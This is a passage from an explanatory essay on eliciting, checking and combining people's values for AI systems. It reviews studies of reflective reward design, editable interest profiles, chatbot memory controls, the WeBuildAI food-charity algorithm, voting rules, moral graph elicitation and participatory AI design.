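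*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) reports two studies with people recruited from the University of Waterloo. In one, 21 people defined what it means for the apple-picking agent to act respectfully. In the other, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option harms someone. After the conversation, each participant judged 50 cases, and the researchers measured how well different models predicted those judgements.

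| Model | Respect | Driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Explained examples, without the reflective questions | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network trained on 30 of the person's judgements | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network trained on 30 judgements from every participant | 48% | 77% |

(The figures for respect are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful clips, because one kind was more common. Guessing would score 50%.)

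The reflective questions improved on explained examples alone by 9 percentage points for respect (p = 0.002) and 12 for the dilemmas (p = 0.05). But for the dilemmas, a small network trained on simple judgements did 14 points better than the conversation.

The conversation needed only four to six clips or dilemmas, but it took people about 16 minutes for respect and 18 for the dilemmas. At the speed they judged the 50 cases, 30 judgements would have taken about eight minutes for respect and seven for the dilemmas. So people spent at least twice as long on the conversation, which produced a noticeably better model for respect but a worse one for the dilemmas. Blair and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and a newer language model might make better use of the same conversation.

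The improvement may also be partly due to the conversation changing participants' views. They judged the test cases after reading the system's guesses and suggestions, and five of the 21 participants in the respect study told interviewers that these had led them to reconsider their definitions. If the conversation changed what someone meant by respect, a model that included the conversation had an advantage in predicting their later judgements. Blair and colleagues see the changes as reflection, and some probably were, but the system's suggestions may also have steered participants.

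People's definitions of respect varied widely. Blair and colleagues found 12 features across the definitions. One person cared only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others each used seven features. Only one pair of participants used exactly the same set. On average, two people shared 36% of the features that either of them used, compared with 46% for the dilemmas. Agreement beyond chance (where 1 is perfect) on the 50 cases was 0.34 for respect and 0.46 for the dilemmas. This may explain why pooling everyone's judgements worked for the dilemmas but did no better than guessing for respect.

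Some of the disagreement could be noise. Nobody judged the same case twice, and Boerstler and colleagues found that people don't always agree with themselves. The differences in features are harder to explain as noise. Most participants also counted some features only if another was present. A sentence can easily express this kind of condition, but a weighted sum can't unless someone adds a feature for the combination.

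In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Belinda Li and colleagues (2023) had language models interview people about topics such as which articles they wanted to read and when it is acceptable to steal. The participants' answers were often more useful for predicting their decisions than instructions they had written or examples they had labelled. Participants also said that the interviews brought up considerations they hadn't anticipated.

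People may think of still more once they see what a system does with their criteria. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues asked nine industry practitioners to help build an automatic grader for a language model's outputs. Grading the outputs led the practitioners to change the criteria they were grading by, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. The commuter might sincerely approve "Avoids unlit car parks after dark" and realise only when the system sends her on a long detour that she doesn't mind the car park if a colleague is with her.

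### Whether people's edits improve the system

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Todd Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) reports an early test of whether people can usefully correct a system's reasons. The program sorted messages by topic and showed people which words had led to each decision. People could add or remove words and change how much each one counted. They understood the system 52% better than people who used a conventional version, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. Unlike questions about values, though, sorting messages has right answers that everyone can check.

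Correcting a system can also make people think less of it. In a 2020 experiment by Donald Honeycutt and colleagues, people reviewed the output of a simulated program that detected objects in images. Those who gave feedback trusted it less and thought it less accurate than those who didn't, even when its accuracy had improved in response. Presumably, people notice errors more when they look for them. So a developer can't judge whether corrections worked by asking people how satisfied they are.

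People's approval of a written profile also poorly predicts how well a system performs with it. In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) asked 64 employees of the music service Deezer to rate 17 descriptions of musical taste, 12 written from their own listening and five from other people's. They rated their own higher, but the profiles they preferred led to only slightly better music recommendations. For one of the three language models that wrote profiles, there was no clear relationship between ratings and recommendation quality. If the commuter edits her profile until it sounds like her, the system may serve her little better than before.

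Sguerra and colleagues suggest that a service could keep one profile to show people and another to make recommendations. That might improve both, but it would defeat the purpose of correction unless edits to the profile people see also changed the one used for recommendations.

One of their participants also gave a good reason to let people write to the system. This person loved Brazilian funk and Afrobeat but rarely played either, mainly because they didn't know how to find good tracks. No system could have learned this from their listening, but they could have explained it in one sentence.

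The largest test of such edits comes from Meta. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers people's interests from their activity on Instagram and Facebook and shows them some of these interests as a list. People can add or suppress interests. The system stores these edits separately from its own inferences and gives them priority, so it can't quietly restore an interest that someone has removed. All the results are the company's own, and interests are narrower than values, but a system that learns values would have to solve many of the same problems.

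When 393 users rated 7,261 of the interests on their lists, they called about 88.5% accurate. Guo and colleagues don't report mixing in any false interests, so we can't tell from this figure how often users would notice one. In 41% of the rejections, the user had looked at the content without being interested in it, and in another 29% the user was no longer interested. A system that learns only from behaviour will keep making these errors, but a person can correct them by saying so.

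Adding an interest usually had a visible effect. On average, people saw a matching video on the same day for 79.6% of the interests they added. Many would have seen one anyway. In a randomised experiment, Guo and colleagues switched off the parts of the system that respond to additions, one after another, and measured how much less often a matching video appeared:

| Part of the system | Fall when switched off |
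|---|---|
| Searching for videos that match the new interest | 13.7 points |
| Reserving places for them at the top of the feed | 11.1 points |
| Raising their scores in the ranking | 8.7 points |
| All of these | 33.5 points |

If the two results are comparable, about 46% of new interests would have received a matching video without any special effort, though Guo and colleagues used a slightly narrower measure in the experiment. The size of each part's effect also depends on the order in which they switched the parts off.

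The biggest gain came from finding new videos to rank. Similarly, even a language model that correctly interprets the commuter's sentence about the car park can't help her if every route on its list ends there.

Guo and colleagues also found that promoting everything that matched an interest would flood people's feeds with it, so the system counts how much of each interest a person has recently seen and promotes it less as the count rises. Updating these counts in real time reduced their measure of flooding by 15.4%. The existing filter for removing interests let some suppressed topics back into people's feeds, and an improved version reduced this by 11.8%.

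People had mixed reactions to the videos they had asked for. They liked 11.55% of them, compared with 9.90% of other recommendations, but were also slightly more likely to skip them within three seconds and spent 10% less time on each. The two groups of videos may have differed in other ways. Still, a system that learned only from viewing time might treat the requests as mistakes, even though someone who asks for more videos about painting may want them despite spending longer on celebrity gossip.

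### What chatbots let people see and change

The major chatbots also keep text about their users, usually under the name of memory. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, describe the controls that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude offer:

| Control | What it does | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Turning memory off | Stops the chatbot from using memories or past chats | It also loses what the user wanted it to remember |
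| Managing individual items | Lets the user inspect and remove what the chatbot has kept | She has to find each item herself |
| Temporary chat (called Incognito in Claude) | Keeps a conversation out of future memory | She has to choose it before the conversation starts |

The information is spread across several places (Xu and colleagues mention memory settings, chat history and activity pages), so a user who removes something from one may have to check the others too. They also cite research showing that people often misunderstand what deleting their data does.

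In a description of ChatGPT's memory from about February 2026, OpenAI tells users, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers." *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) quotes this but reports that only 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates followed a direct command from the user. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), Dash, Wu and colleagues found that people who donated their ChatGPT data had explicitly asked for 84 of their 2,050 memories, or 4%. The researchers searched for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed some indirect requests.

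This isn't necessarily a fault, because a system that stored only what people dictated would not learn much about them. OpenAI also explains in its documentation that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked. But the system produced most of the list, so the user needs to check it as she would any other inference.

The list can contain a lot about her values. Dash and colleagues had a language model classify the entries, and it found psychological information in 52% of them, including people's desires, intentions and beliefs. One entry records that a user fears failure, especially in major career decisions. The researchers judged that 84% of the entries followed directly from what people had told ChatGPT. The other 16% presumably include most of ChatGPT's guesses, which are the entries a user most needs to see.

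However, none of the controls that Xu and colleagues describe shows how much weight the chatbot gives a memory, which answers the memory affected, or what the chatbot infers from past conversations without writing it down. Meta's list shows only the top-ranked part of a larger set of interests, and Guo and colleagues say it doesn't reveal everything the recommender has learned. A person who reads her whole list and finds no mistakes has therefore checked only part of the model.

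Xu and colleagues propose letting people set rules in advance about what a chatbot remembers. They collected 179 cases in which people had told a chatbot something and later wanted it forgotten, and sorted these into 15 categories, including emotionally vulnerable experiences, which standard lists of sensitive data leave out. Their tool, FENCE, lets a user choose which categories to protect and keeps any conversation that falls into them out of memory. Fifteen people who tried it found it more usable and trustworthy than deleting memories afterwards. All of them had wanted a chatbot to forget something before, so they were likely to welcome such a tool.

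A standing rule saves effort, but it can remove too much. Suppose the commuter sets a rule to protect conversations about her health, then tells the chatbot that she had a panic attack in the unlit car park and wants to park somewhere brighter. Unless she made an exception, FENCE would keep the whole conversation out of memory, including her request. The chatbot would still help her that evening, but it might suggest the same car park the next week.

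None of these studies measures how many users look at what a system has stored about them, or how many correct it. Dash and colleagues come closest, finding that 25 of the 80 people whose data they analysed had asked ChatGPT at least once to remember, change or forget something. But that count combines additions with corrections, and presumably misses anyone who edited the list in the settings. Guo and colleagues report what happened after people added interests, but not what share of users did so.

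Without those figures, an unedited list is little evidence that its entries are correct. In the earlier example, checking cut the share of wrong models from 30% to about 19% among those approved. If 30% of entries are wrong but only one user in ten checks them, about 29% of the remaining entries are wrong, nearly the same as with no checking.

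## Approving a model that combines many people's values

When a system makes one decision for several people, an accurate model of each person's values isn't enough, because the system also needs a way to combine them. People can then approve or reject three separate things:

- the model of their own values
- the method that combines the models
- the combined result, meaning the decision or policy that comes out

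A person can approve one of these without approving the others. Suppose the commuter starts sharing a car with two colleagues, Joan and Peter, and the system has to choose between routes A and B for all three.

| Person | Safety | Speed | Thrift | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commuter | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Joan | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Peter | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
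| Average | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Each person checks their own weights and correctly approves them. The system then averages the weights and chooses B, which the commuter and Joan both reject.

None of the three models is wrong. Averaging favors B because A would be 0.23 worse than B for Peter, while B is only 0.06 and 0.04 worse than A for the other two. A majority vote would choose A, and then Peter would object. Averaging also assumes that a point on Peter's scale matters as much as a point on the commuter's. Their choices of road can't show whether it does, because the system makes each person's weights add up to one only by convention.

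A "no" to the combined decision is therefore hard to interpret. The commuter may think her own weights are wrong, that averaging is unfair, or that Peter has exaggerated his fear of bends. She may also say "yes" to a route she would have voted against, just as people accept the result of an election they lost.

Different groups' values can lead to opposite policies. McGregor (2022), in *Participation Interfaces for Human-Centered AI*, describes a simulation of wildfire management in which the recommended policy was to put out every fire if the system used home owners' values, and to let every fire burn if it used naturalists' values. Both groups could approve perfect models of their own values and be no closer to a joint policy. McGregor regards the choice between the two policies as a political question that needs a political process.

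### A food charity's algorithm

For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops and other donors call the charity when they have surplus food. A dispatcher picks a recipient, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there. Dispatchers often chose convenient recipients, and 20% of the recipients got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, but someone had to decide how it should weigh need against distance. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest recipient saves driving but can leave poorer areas with less.

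The 23 participants were three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. (One "volunteer" was a couple who took part together.) The process had four steps:

1. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two possible recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed on up to eight factors, including travel time, poverty rate, number of clients and weeks since the last donation. The researchers fitted a set of weights to the answers.
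2. Participants who continued wrote their own rule by giving points to each factor. They tried it on a few comparisons and adjusted it. Thirteen people later answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their learned model.
3. The researchers showed each person graphs of both models, labelled only "Model X" and "Model Y". They went through every test case in which the models disagreed with each other or with the person's own answer, and the person chose a model.
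4. For each donation, every participant's model ranked all the available recipients, and a voting rule combined the rankings.

Of the fifteen people who got as far as choosing a model, ten chose the one learned from their comparisons and five chose the rule they had written. Many of those who chose the learned model had built it last, so it reflected their current thinking, and some thought it weighed the factors with more nuance. Four of the five who chose their own rule did so because it included the factors they cared about and no others. The learned models sometimes included patterns that people disagreed with, such as giving more and more weight to larger organisations.

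The fifth, who worked for a recipient organisation, chose a rule that predicted 76% of his answers to new comparisons instead of a learned model that predicted 90%. He didn't trust his case-by-case answers and thought policy should follow from principles. A staff member had written a rule that favoured poorer areas, but her answers to the comparisons favoured short journeys. She chose the learned model because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

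So predictive accuracy didn't settle which model was right for either of them. Across the 14 people with complete data, the learned models predicted an average of 83% of new answers and the written rules 78%, but a person can reasonably disown some of the answers a model predicts. The method also seems to have influenced what people said they valued. Several found the comparisons emotional because they pictured real organisations, while writing a rule made them think more abstractly.

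Lee and colleagues report that participants felt confident their models represented them. The study's display was unusually good because it hid where each model came from and showed people the decisions it led to. But both of a participant's models came from their own input, so the study doesn't show how often people would have approved a wrong one.

Eight participants also dropped out before choosing a model, but the final algorithm still included the models built from their first comparisons. Those eight models accounted for about 20 out of 100 votes under the voting weights described below.

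### Who gets how many votes

The algorithm combined the rankings using the Borda rule. Each model gives no points to the recipient it ranks last, one point to the next, and so on. The recipient with the highest total wins. Lee and colleagues chose this rule because it is fairly simple and works well with noisy estimates of what people want.

However, the winner can depend on options that nobody would choose. If the three colleagues use the Borda rule for routes A and B alone, A wins by two points to one. Now suppose they also consider two near-copies of B, each slightly worse than B in every respect. The commuter and Joan rank A first, B second and the copies last, while Peter ranks B first, the copies next and A last. A gets 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 points and B gets 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so B wins. The charity had 380 eligible recipients, and some were presumably very alike. A participant couldn't discover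 this problem by checking her own model.

All but one participant thought votes should depend on a person's role. On average, they gave 46% of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Donors mostly agreed that they should count least, since their involvement ends when the food leaves their premises. The study included only three staff members, so each had about 15 votes out of 100, compared with three for each person from a recipient organisation and fewer than two for each donor.

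Participants generally approved of the voting rule. Five liked that it gave every recipient a score, and four called it democratic or compared it to elections. But three had trouble thinking of an alternative, and one of them said that was why he was okay with it. Seeing the same donations allocated by two or three different rules would have given them something to compare.

They then tried a tool that listed the 12 highest-scoring recipients for a donation, along with each group's average ranking. The list often left out every group's first choice, and seven people asked to see those. All participants said that including different groups made the algorithm seem fairer. One volunteer agreed that it was fair because everyone had helped to build it. But she trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, which mattered most to her,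 and the researchers would have missed this if they had asked only about fairness.

### What the combined model did, and what the charity got

Lee and colleagues ran the combined model on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with the dispatchers'.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Combined model |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 is equal, 100 is one recipient getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
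| Share of donations going to the less-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the areas served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The combined model spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas without longer drives. It is less clear how much of this came from the participants' values. Choosing recipients at random was even more equal, with an inequality score of 32, so much of the improvement may come from considering every eligible recipient instead of the few that a busy dispatcher remembers. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence that the participants' values mattered, because random choice wouldn't favour those areas. These results came from a simulation, so they couldn't show whether recipients would have accepted the food or volunteers would have agreed to drive it.

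The process changed some of the staff's ideas before any new software existed. Staff members found that some of them favoured mid-sized organisations and others large ones. They had also assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely. One staff member wondered whether she had been hearing only from the people who complained.

The charity wasn't yet using the combined model when the study appeared. In 2024, Food Rescue Hero, the software platform the charity uses, introduced Suggested Nonprofits, which gives dispatchers a ranked list of recipients. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* credits research with Min Kyung Lee for identifying the most important factors, but doesn't mention any voting by stakeholders' models. The tool removes recipients that are closed or can't take the food, then favours those that are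 nearby or haven't had a donation for a while. Food Rescue Hero (2024) reports that less-served organisations have since received more food, but gives no figures.

Distance and time since the last donation are the two factors the charity's staff had weighted most heavily. The tool doesn't yet use data on food insecurity because the available figures don't cover every area where the platform operates. So the tool reflects some of the participants' priorities, but apparently not the models they approved. The volunteer who cared most about poverty and access to food would still find little of her own model in it.

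### Asking which values are wiser

The charity's participants could weigh only the factors that the researchers had selected. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, let people describe their values in words. They recruited a representative sample of 500 Americans and used three deliberately divisive questions that someone might put to a chatbot, including one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Their method, moral graph elicitation, works like this:

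1. A language model interviews each participant about what matters in answering the question.
2. It writes a short statement of her value, called a values card, for her to confirm.
3. She compares cards and says which value is wiser in that situation.
4. The system combines everyone's judgements into a "moral graph". Each link in the graph records a situation and two cards, and points to the wiser one.

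Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a criterion that people use in choosing and that isn't merely instrumental. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might want a place where the two of them can talk intimately. This is a value because it reflects something the person cares about for its own sake. The restaurant also needs to be open, but that criterion is only instrumental.

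Cards written this way are more specific than words like "freedom" or "tradition", and they may conflict less. One card from the abortion question is about encouraging the girl to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda. Another is about helping her find wiser, more experienced people in her life. Klingefjord and colleagues associate the first with the political left and the second with the right, but a chatbot could do both in one answer.

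Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if it didn't rank their own value as the wisest. With 500 people, the sampling error is only about three percentage points either way, but the percentages are much harder to interpret.

These results are good evidence that people found the process acceptable, which matters if the aim is a model whose values the public will accept as legitimate. They are weaker evidence that the cards were accurate, because people readily accept flattering or vague descriptions of themselves, and few would reject a card about helping a frightened girl to think clearly. Many participants said they came away with a better idea of what was important to them. The interview may have helped them discover it, or the language model may have suggested it.

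An average can also hide a dissatisfied minority. About 55 of the 500 participants didn't feel well represented. If they all belonged to a group of 75 people, or 15% of the sample, nearly three-quarters of that group would not have felt well represented.

Participants did not approve a chatbot's behaviour either, because Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph to future work. Planting errors would make the approvals more informative here too. Researchers could offer some participants a card from someone who disagreed with them and show others a graph with some links reversed.

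### Writing rules in advance or noticing problems in use

Another approach is to ask the public for rules. In constitutional AI, developers write a short list of principles, a language model uses them to judge which of two responses is better, and the developers train the final model on those judgements. In 2023, Ganguli and colleagues instead gathered the principles from the public, a method they called Collective Constitutional AI. People submitted statements on Polis, an online platform, and voted on each other's. Polis looks for statements with broad support across groups that otherwise disagree.

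Suppose one group has 80 members and another has 20. If everyone in the larger group likes a statement and everyone in the smaller group dislikes it, the statement gets 80 votes. A second statement, liked by three-quarters of each group, gets only 75 votes but has broad support. Choosing the second statement protects the smaller group from rules that it opposes.

It may also favour statements too vague to oppose. Klingefjord and colleagues list statements that the project identified as shared values, including "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". They object that two people who vote for the same statement may not mean the same thing by it, and that nothing determines which principle takes priority when several apply. They are promoting a rival method, so they presumably didn't choose the most impressive examples. Still, people on both sides of the abortion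 debate could sincerely approve "always do the right thing" and then reject each other's idea of a good answer.

Public rules have one advantage over values cards. Participants write the statements themselves, with no interviewer to influence their wording, whereas a language model writes the cards. The moral graph contains more specific values, but the process of making it leaves more opportunities for steering.

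Both methods ask people what they want before showing them what the system does with it. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026) started instead from problems people had already noticed. For two weeks, 12 researchers who used language models in their work kept a diary of responses that didn't fit the situation, recording what they had asked for, what went wrong and what they did about it. In four workshops of about three hours each, small groups then discussed which values had been at risk and designed ways to intervene, using pictures as metaphors and interface elements such as sliders and buttons.

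Participants experienced most problems as unexpected responses, failed tasks or failed social exchanges, and less often as abstract ethical violations. This suggests that a public vote on ethical principles could miss much of what bothers people in everyday use. Some participants wanted to adjust the model or understand it better, while others saw choosing not to use it as a way to act on their values, an option that a vote on what an AI should be like doesn't usually offer.

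The study is small, and Arzberger and colleagues recruited through their own academic networks. Participants imagined new controls but did not test them on a working system. The diaries may still be the most useful part for developers, because each entry records an objection to an actual response, whereas someone can write "The AI should be unbiased" without having any particular response in mind.

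### Consulting people once

The charity's participants who finished the study attended at least four sessions, and such repeated involvement is rare. Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 papers on participation in AI design and interviewed 12 of their authors. Of the 68 projects that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 engaged with them only once. Three of the 80 involved community members throughout.

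An interviewee in one project that used models of people to allocate resources compared building the models to "trying to hit a moving target", because many participants' priorities were very different by the end of the process. Someone might begin by caring only about getting resources close to home, then start comparing cases and wonder whether poverty and income should count too.

This kind of change is often an improvement, since people are taking others' needs into account. But it means a single session produces a model of what someone thought that day, and people's moral choices vary even without new information. If the researchers had stopped after the first few comparisons, a participant could have approved a model that was accurate at the time but that she would have rejected by the end.

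Asking people about every decision isn't practical either. The same interviewee said that each allocation had to happen within a minute or two and that nobody could vote 100 times a day. This is why models vote in people's place. Delgado and colleagues warn that such models become outdated. A simple precaution would be to give each approval an expiry date and to ask people some of the same questions again before renewing it.

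### Who takes part and who can say no

The people who take part may not resemble the people affected. At the food charity, all but one of the participants were white, and none were the clients who ate the food. Lee and colleagues explain that clients usually don't know how the food reaches them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff from recipient organisations spoke for them. The combined model did send more food to poorer areas, which is the best defence of this arrangement. But clients may care about something that none of the eight factors covers, such as whether they can collect the food after work, and nobody in the study was well placed to notice the omission. The interviewee from the allocation project similarly regretted that the team had started with the people it could easily contact and left out some of those it most wanted to help.

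A representative sample deals with part of this problem, but only some people in a sample of 500 Americans will ever have faced the decision in question. Klingefjord and colleagues found that participants often judged the values of women who had sought advice about abortion to be the wisest, although no one had told the system to treat those women as experts. This is a good reply, but it depends on other people recognising wisdom that comes from experiences they haven't had, and it may work less well for a group that the majority dislikes.

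Participants also differ in how much they know, and possibly in how much effort they put into their models. The volunteer who worried about poverty had worked hard on hers and couldn't tell whether others had done the same. The participants themselves proposed giving the charity's staff nearly half the votes, which was a reasonable response to the staff's greater knowledge. But the extra votes also affect how much poverty matters, and knowing more about food deliveries doesn't give staff more authority over that. In a choice between two recipients, staff and donors could together outvote everyone else by 57 to 43, whereas they would lose by 9 to 14 if each model had one vote.

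It would be better to use the staff's knowledge to establish the facts, such as which pantries have a refrigerator, and to let everyone decide how much each factor counts. Suggested Nonprofits already does something like the first part when it removes recipients that can't take the food. Facts and values aren't always easy to separate, because experience also teaches people which values conflict in practice. A staff member could explain such a conflict to the other participants before they vote, without needing 15 votes herself.

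People's approval also means less if they cannot refuse. Of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, only eight let participants influence the AI model itself, such as its features or objectives, and none let them decide against using AI. The second finding partly reflects how the researchers selected papers, because if a community had rejected an AI system at the outset, there would probably have been no paper about designing it.

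Some practitioners argued that even two hours of participation is better than none, and they are often right. The food charity's participants influenced how the algorithm weighed need against distance, although they didn't decide whether to have an algorithm, and the dispatchers kept the final say. Delgado and colleagues answer that token participation can be worse than none, because it can reinforce existing inequalities of power or replace more meaningful participation.

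Someone who expects her rejection to change nothing has little reason to look carefully for errors, so her approval is weak evidence that the model is right. Developers should therefore say in advance what effect rejections will have. They might promise to withdraw the combined model if more than a third of any group rejects its decisions.

McGregor describes a $5 million AI competition in which more than 30 judges ranked the entries and an algorithm combined their rankings into one list. A small panel could then change the list by moving entries up or down, and could see how far each change went against the judges' rankings. The panel advanced most, but not all, of the algorithm's choices. The other judges had no such control, and McGregor accepts that tools like this don't settle who should hold the power to decide. At the food charity, a similar tool could let recipient organisations challenge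 an allocation and see which groups' rankings the change would override. It could also let people withdraw their own models, including the eight people who left before choosing one.
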